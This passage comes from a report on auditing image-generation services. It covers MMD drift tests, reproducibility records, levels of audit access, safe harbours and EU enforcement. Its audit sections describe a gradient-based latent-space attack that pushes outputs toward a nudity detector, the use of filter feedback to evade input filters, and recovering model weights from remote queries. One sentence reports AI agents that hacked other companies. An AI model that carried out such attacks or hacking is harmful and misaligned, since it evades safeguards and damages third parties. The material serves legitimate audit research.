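This equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. Testers often use the median distance between the pictures as the scale σ.

For one prompt, let x₁, …, x_m be the March embeddings and y₁, …, y_n the June ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets is estimated as:

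MMD² = [average of k(x_i, x_j) over i ≠ j] + [average of k(y_i, y_j) over i ≠ j] − 2 × [average of k(x_i, y_j) over all i and j]

If the service has not changed, a March picture should resemble a June picture about as much as it resembles another March picture, and MMD² should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.62 within March, 0.60 within June and 0.58 between the months, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06.

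The tester calculates this for every prompt and takes the average. To find out whether the average could be due to chance, the tester runs a permutation test. For each prompt, a program shuffles the 40 pictures, labels 20 of them "March" and 20 "June" at random, and calculates everything again. Shuffling within each prompt keeps the subjects the same in both groups. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is:

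p = (1 + number of shuffles with an average at least as large as the real one) / (1 + 999)

If four shuffles reach the real value, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A difference that large would be rare if the service had stayed the same.

Unlike a comparison of the average March and June pictures, MMD can also detect a change in variety. If a service started returning nearly the same layout every time, the averages might barely change, but the June pictures would be more similar to each other than the March pictures were.

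Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this kind of test on language models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta released. In trials with known alterations, such as reduced numerical precision, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with about ten samples per prompt. Image researchers already use MMD, for example in the Kernel Inception Distance, but mostly to compare generated pictures with real ones.

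Gao and colleagues had the weights for Meta's Llama, so they could produce reference answers at any time, but someone testing GPT Image needs to have collected the March pictures in March. At the 21 cents an image that Artificial Analysis lists for OpenAI's "max" setting, the 2,000 pictures would cost about $420. Lower quality settings cost less, but the test would then apply only to those settings.

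To avoid some false alarms, the tester should first compare two sets of outputs collected on the same day, because a service might send requests to servers with slightly different software. If those sets differ, a difference between March and June may not reflect a change over time. A tester who runs the check every week and raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05 should expect two or three false alarms a year, since 52 × 0.05 is 2.6. Refusals have no embedding, so the tester needs to count them separately.

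### What a detected change doesn't tell you

If the test finds a change, the tester doesn't know which part of the service caused it. New weights, a revised rewriter, a different upscaler and a corrected default can all move the embeddings. A test of low-fidelity edits run before and after the January 2026 fix might well have found a clear difference, and a tester without OpenAI's changelog could easily have blamed the image model.

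The test doesn't show whether the service improved. Bing's users disliked PR16, while Microsoft had found it "a bit better on average" in its own tests, and a large MMD would have been compatible with both opinions. The test also doesn't show when the change happened, except that it was between the two collections.

A detected change may also be too small to matter. With enough pictures, a tester can detect a slight shift in colour that has no effect on, say, the share of doctors drawn as men. Finding out whether that share has changed requires measuring it again directly.

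A test that detects no change is evidence only about the prompts and settings it covered. Ordinary text prompts wouldn't have revealed the editing problem in GPT Image 1.5. The encoder may also fail to capture the feature that changed, such as small lettering.

### Keeping an open-weight model

Researchers who download an open-weight model can use it for as long as they have the files. They can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing even one byte will almost certainly produce a different code. Someone who obtains the model years later can recalculate the checksum to check whether their copy is identical.

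Downloadable models can disappear too. In August 2024, Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Other people had copies, and anyone with the original file's checksum could check whether a copy matched it.

Hosted access to an open-weight model can end, just as access to any other API can. Microsoft planned to retire Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on Azure on July 31, 2026. Customers who relied on Azure had to move elsewhere, but people who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model.

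Identical weights don't guarantee identical pictures, however. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In a common 16-bit format, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because the format can't store 2049 and rounds it down, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Different graphics cards and software versions may add numbers in different orders, and the small differences that result can grow across 50 generation steps. They usually change details rather than the whole scene.

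The seed can cause a larger difference, because two programs may turn the same seed into different random noise. Researchers can avoid this by saving the noise itself. For the compressed grid described earlier, that takes about one megabyte per picture at 32-bit precision.

To reproduce a paper's images, readers need the model, the seed, the number of steps, the sampling method (the rule for moving from one step to the next) and the strength of prompt guidance. They also need to know which text encoder and image decoder the paper used, which may come as separate files.

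Hosting companies may run a lower-precision build of a model, and the results of Gao and colleagues are a good reason not to assume that a hosted model matches the published one. A researcher who uses FLUX through a hosting company is testing an API, with most of the problems that involves, even though the weights are public. However, this researcher can download the weights, generate reference pictures and use the MMD test to compare the hosted model's pictures with them.

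### What a study should record

Most of this costs very little at the time of a study, and some of it is impossible to recover later.

| What to record | Why someone will need it |
|---|---|
| The exact model name, preferably a dated snapshot, and the time of every request | To match the results with later announcements of fixes and switches |
| The route (API, app or reseller), the account type and the region | Services can treat these differently |
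| Every setting, including defaults | A default may change or turn out not to have worked |
| Original prompts and any rewritten versions the service returned | To rerun the rewritten prompts on an open-weight model |
| Every image in its original file format | Resizing and compression can destroy the fine traces that some analyses use |
| Refusals, errors and discarded attempts | To calculate rates that include them |
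| The judge's name, instructions and individual answers | To separate a change in the judge from a change in the generator |
| Two extra sets of images from fixed prompts, made at the start and end of the study | To test whether the service changed during the study |
| For open-weight models, checksums of all files, the software, graphics card and precision, and the starting noise | To remake the pictures as closely as possible |

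Researchers can't always publish the images they test, because some are illegal to share and others may infringe copyright or show real people. In those cases they can publish the prompts, settings and scores where that is safe, along with a checksum for each image file. If they later give another researcher lawful access to the images, that researcher can use the checksums to check whether the files are the ones originally scored.

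## Evaluation with more access than the public has

Testers who use a model only through an API can record only what they send to the service and what it returns. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors of AI systems need more than this. Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe grey-box access, which reveals some internal information, such as token probabilities. They also describe outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. People who download FLUX 3 Image Klein, for example, get the weights but none of the outside-the-box material.

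Many of their examples involve language models, but most of the arguments also apply to image generators.

### Tests that need more than prompts

Testers who can only send prompts may miss rare failures. Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary prompts makes a service return a sexual picture of a real person. A tester who sends 10,000 prompts has about a 9.5% chance of seeing one (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000). At the 3 billion images a week that OpenAI reported, the same rate would produce about 30,000 such pictures a week.

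A tester with the weights can search for failures instead of waiting for them. The search uses a gradient, which shows how a small change in each number inside the model would change the result. Let e be the text encoder's output for a harmless prompt, and let s be the score that a nudity detector gives the finished picture. A program then changes e again and again:

e ← e + η × (gradient of s(D(G(e, seed))) with respect to e)

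Here η is the step size, and each step should make the picture more likely to set off the detector. Casper and colleagues call this a latent-space attack because it alters numbers inside the model rather than the prompt. A thorough search that finds nothing is much better evidence of safety than 10,000 harmless pictures. A success is harder to interpret, because there may be no prompt that produces the e the program found, and customers of an API-only service can't enter e directly.

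Testers of closed models can use this method indirectly, by developing an attack on an open-weight model and then trying it on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open-weight models.

Internal activations can show whether a model has information it might misuse. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a chatbot's image generator draws people differently depending on the user's apparent ethnicity, when the only clue is a name earlier in the conversation. A black-box tester can compare pictures from conversations signed with typically Swedish and typically Nigerian names. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the kind of name from the model's activations when the drawing starts. If the probe fails, the generator probably isn't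 using that information. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about language models and users' politics. But a probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form, and finding the information doesn't prove that it affects the picture.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer suppressed but did not remove. If a model draws only clothed people, the developer may have kept nudity out of the training data, or may have trained the model afterwards to avoid it. An auditor could fine-tune the model on 50 nude pictures and see how quickly it learns. Fast learning would suggest that the ability was already there, especially if a similar model trained without nudity needed far more pictures.

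For other questions, auditors need documents. Alvero and colleagues found that generated faces scored as more attractive than photographs of real people. If a developer had paid raters to choose the better of two pictures, the raters' instructions and nationalities might help explain the result, but an auditor couldn't learn either from the weights.

Casper and colleagues also write that black-box access doesn't let auditors study filters separately from the rest of a system. That is true of a service that returns only pictures and unexplained refusals, but not of every service, since Youchuan's error 403 identifies a rejected prompt. Access to the generator's weights wouldn't solve this problem either, because an auditor would also need the filters.

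### Replies from auditors and developers

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) is a blunt reply from someone who audits algorithms for a living. It argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is a job for the people who fix it. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest. This is persuasive for many questions about image services. A regulator who finds that a service returns near-copies of film frames doesn't need to know which layer of the network stores them.

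mathbabe describes using all available historical data on how a system treated real people. For ChatGPT, that would mean logs of users' prompts and pictures, which outsiders don't have. Casper and colleagues would probably count such logs as outside-the-box access, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

People disagree about whether a system's inner workings matter if it consistently passes its tests. They can matter for an image service, which may pass only because of a filter that could later fail.

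*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. Black-box tests work on a system of any design, and their results reflect how it behaves in practice. This is useful to anyone who wants to know what an image service's customers receive.

White-box audits also face the practical objection that nobody can yet interpret a large network's internals reliably. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem. The objection weakens the case for probes more than the case for fine-tuning or gradient searches, which don't require anyone to understand the network.

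Developers worry more about theft, because someone who stole the weights of GPT Image could run it without filters, and OpenAI could not recall the copy. Auditors might also leak trade secrets. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and propose ways to run white-box tests without letting auditors copy the model.

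### Access without a copy of the weights

Several arrangements give testers more than ordinary customers get while the weights stay with the developer.

| Arrangement | What it exposes in the service formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seeds | The effect of a changed prompt on G, with less random variation | Midjourney, Ideogram and Adobe offer them |
| Rewritten prompt in the response | R | DALL-E 3's API returned it, which let Urman and colleagues find stereotypes in it |
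| Filter decisions in the response | I and O | Youchuan reports rejected prompts and returns an "audits" field |
| Research endpoint with filters off | What R, E, G and D produce without I and O | OpenAI measured unfiltered output itself for Images 2.0 |
| Remote white-box session | The internals of E, G and D | OpenAI's fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5, a language model, is a very limited version |
| Secure facility | Whatever the developer makes available there, possibly all six parts and the training data | Midjourney let the artists suing it inspect source code |
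| Preserved copy of a retired model | No hidden part by itself, but it makes reruns possible | Midjourney still lets users select older versions |

A research endpoint would be especially useful for safety tests. Outsiders could compare it with the public service to estimate how many harmful images the filters miss, a figure that now comes only from OpenAI.

Reporting filter decisions is easy, but it also helps people who want to evade the filters. They could change a prompt one word at a time until it passed the input filter. A developer could reduce this risk by showing the decisions only to approved researchers.

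A developer must keep more than the generator to preserve a retired service properly. DALL-E 3's weights alone would not reproduce a ChatGPT picture from 2024, because ChatGPT rewrote the user's prompt before sending it to the model.

Remote white-box sessions are hard to secure because an auditor may be able to reconstruct the model's weights from the results of their requests. Suppose one layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, and an auditor can choose x and read the result. Setting the first entry of x to 1 and the rest to 0 returns the first column of W. Repeating this for every entry recovers the whole matrix, which takes 4,096 requests if the layer has 4,096 inputs. Casper and colleagues warn about reconstruction of this general kind and suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also describe having auditors write their tests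 on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real model and data.

Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that can prove which program it ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The enclave held Anthropic's model and the institute's biology questions, and issued certificates showing that it had run only code that both sides approved. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours.

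An enclave for an image model could hold the generator, a set of secret prompts and an automated judge, and release only the scores. The developer would never see the prompts, so it couldn't train on them. But automated judges make mistakes, and people could catch those mistakes only if the enclave also released some of the images.

Casper and colleagues suggest bringing auditors to a secure room at the developer's premises for white-box access without such limits. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and that financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality rules and laws on independence.

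Later proposals are more specific. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The highest level might suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to model internals, source code and training data is still highly limited, and that developers decide who gets any access.

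### Midjourney's data in the studios' hands

The largest known handover of data from a closed image developer came through a court. The September 2026 order in the film studios' case gives their lawyers and experts Midjourney's training data. According to PayAuthors, the data goes into Google Cloud storage that the studios' side controls and Midjourney cannot access. This arrangement matters for other audits because an auditor working on a developer's premises might reveal what the audit was looking for, whereas the studios' experts can search in private.

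Midjourney must also hand over any embeddings it kept. If these include image embeddings, the experts could search for pictures similar to a film frame without first processing billions of files. The two sides split the cost of transfer and storage.

Courts' arrangements for access vary. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about books, the plaintiffs had to view the datasets at Anthropic, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Disney sues Midjourney, Sarah Andersen seeks all datasets used by Midjourney* (2025).

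The order covers data, so it won't show how the filters or the prompt rewriter work. The artists' case shows that written questions are a poor substitute for access. The artists had asked Midjourney to describe in detail how it trains its image models. In December 2025, they asked the court to make Midjourney answer more fully, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Discovery Dispute Midjourney filtering of data* (2025).

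### Account suspensions and safe harbours

Researchers without a court order or an invitation have to test as customers, under the developer's terms. Midjourney's terms prohibit automated tools and reverse engineering, and the company can close the accounts of users who break them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen's accounts without warning or justification after the tests for near-copies. The lost subscriptions could quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote the paper, so this description is first-hand but gives only one side.

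The paper also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended researchers, and that Midjourney suspended the most. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers can't check these reports. They also compared seven companies' policies against eight criteria. Midjourney met one, which was having a way to appeal. It had no researcher access programme and no legal protection for testers.

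The threat of suspension may affect image research in particular. Longpre et al. write that researchers might study text instead of more provocative images to avoid trouble. They base this on informal discussions with colleagues, which can't show how common it is.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow published rules. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue these testers, including under US laws against hacking and against bypassing copyright protections. Under a technical safe harbour, developers would protect testers' accounts by offering appeals and restoring any accounts suspended by mistake. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that a developer couldn't select only researchers it favours.

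These promises would have helped Southen keep his accounts, but the rules might have delayed publication. Longpre and colleagues expect researchers to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, whereas Marcus and Southen published only weeks after the tests began.

A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. This is a bigger problem for image generators than for chatbots, because making certain pictures is a crime in some countries, even for research. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide clear guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbours for such tests.

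OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though its exact scope remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that other companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover unintended behaviour and outputs as well as traditional security flaws. It protects researchers only if the developer has adopted it, so anyone planning to test Midjourney or GPT Image still needs to check the developer's policy.

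### What the EU's AI Office can demand

Regulators can evaluate a model without its developer's permission. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

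The European Commission's guidelines count large text-to-image models as general-purpose under the EU AI Act, and Midjourney has published the training summary that the Act requires of such models. A court could still read the Act's definition more narrowly. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of tasks, and a company could argue that generating images is only one task.

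The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices") reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

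The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models other questions, including how much access they give outside evaluators. It did not name the recipients, so it's unclear whether any of these requests concerned an image generator. Midjourney had already published its summary, so the Commission had no reason to contact it about a missing one.

The best-known cases since then have involved AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such cases.

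In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexualised pictures under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that from December 2 the AI Act bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. Private researchers often can't legally test whether a system generates child sexual abuse material, so regulators may have to arrange those tests themselves.

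The AI Office may not have enough people to do much of this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Mätzler reports that the office has gained a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee who knows how a prompt rewriter works could tell the office more than it would learn from thousands of test images.

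### Releasing weights or supervising access

Developers could satisfy some auditors by releasing weights and others by admitting them under supervision. The two options answer different questions.

| Question | Released weights | Supervised access to a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the generator make harmful images without filters? | Yes | Yes, if the developer turns the filters off |
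| What do the service's customers receive? | No, unless the service runs the same files with no hidden steps | Yes, if auditors test the same system that customers use |
| Does the prompt rewriter cause a bias? | Only if the developer releases the rewriter too | Yes, if auditors can switch it off |
| Was a particular picture in the training set? | Only an uncertain answer from a membership test | Yes, if auditors can search the data |
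| How easily could someone remove the model's safety training? | Yes | Yes, if auditors can fine-tune the model |
| Would another team get the same result in five years? | Yes, apart from small numerical differences | Only if the developer keeps the system and admits the team |

The main advantage of releasing weights is that critics can test whatever they like and publish when they like, without applying for access. But people who want to remove the safeguards can also get the weights.

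Supervised access can reveal more about a commercial service, because it can include the rewriter, the filters and the training data. However, the developer may choose the auditors, limit their questions or delay their report. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that personal connections help people get into existing access programmes. Having an independent body choose the auditors would reduce this problem.

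A developer could also show auditors a safer system than the one it sells. Auditors could check for this by sending the same prompts to the public service from ordinary accounts and comparing the two sets of pictures with the MMD test. The filters and any prompt rewriting would need to be the same in both systems, or the test would detect those differences too.

A company could also use the two approaches in turn, giving researchers supervised access while it sells a model and releasing the weights after it stops. DALL-E 3 would be a good candidate for release, because OpenAI no longer sells it through the API and its weights have probably lost much of their commercial value. With the weights, researchers could rerun tests of the generator, but OpenAI would have to accept that anyone could run it without filters.
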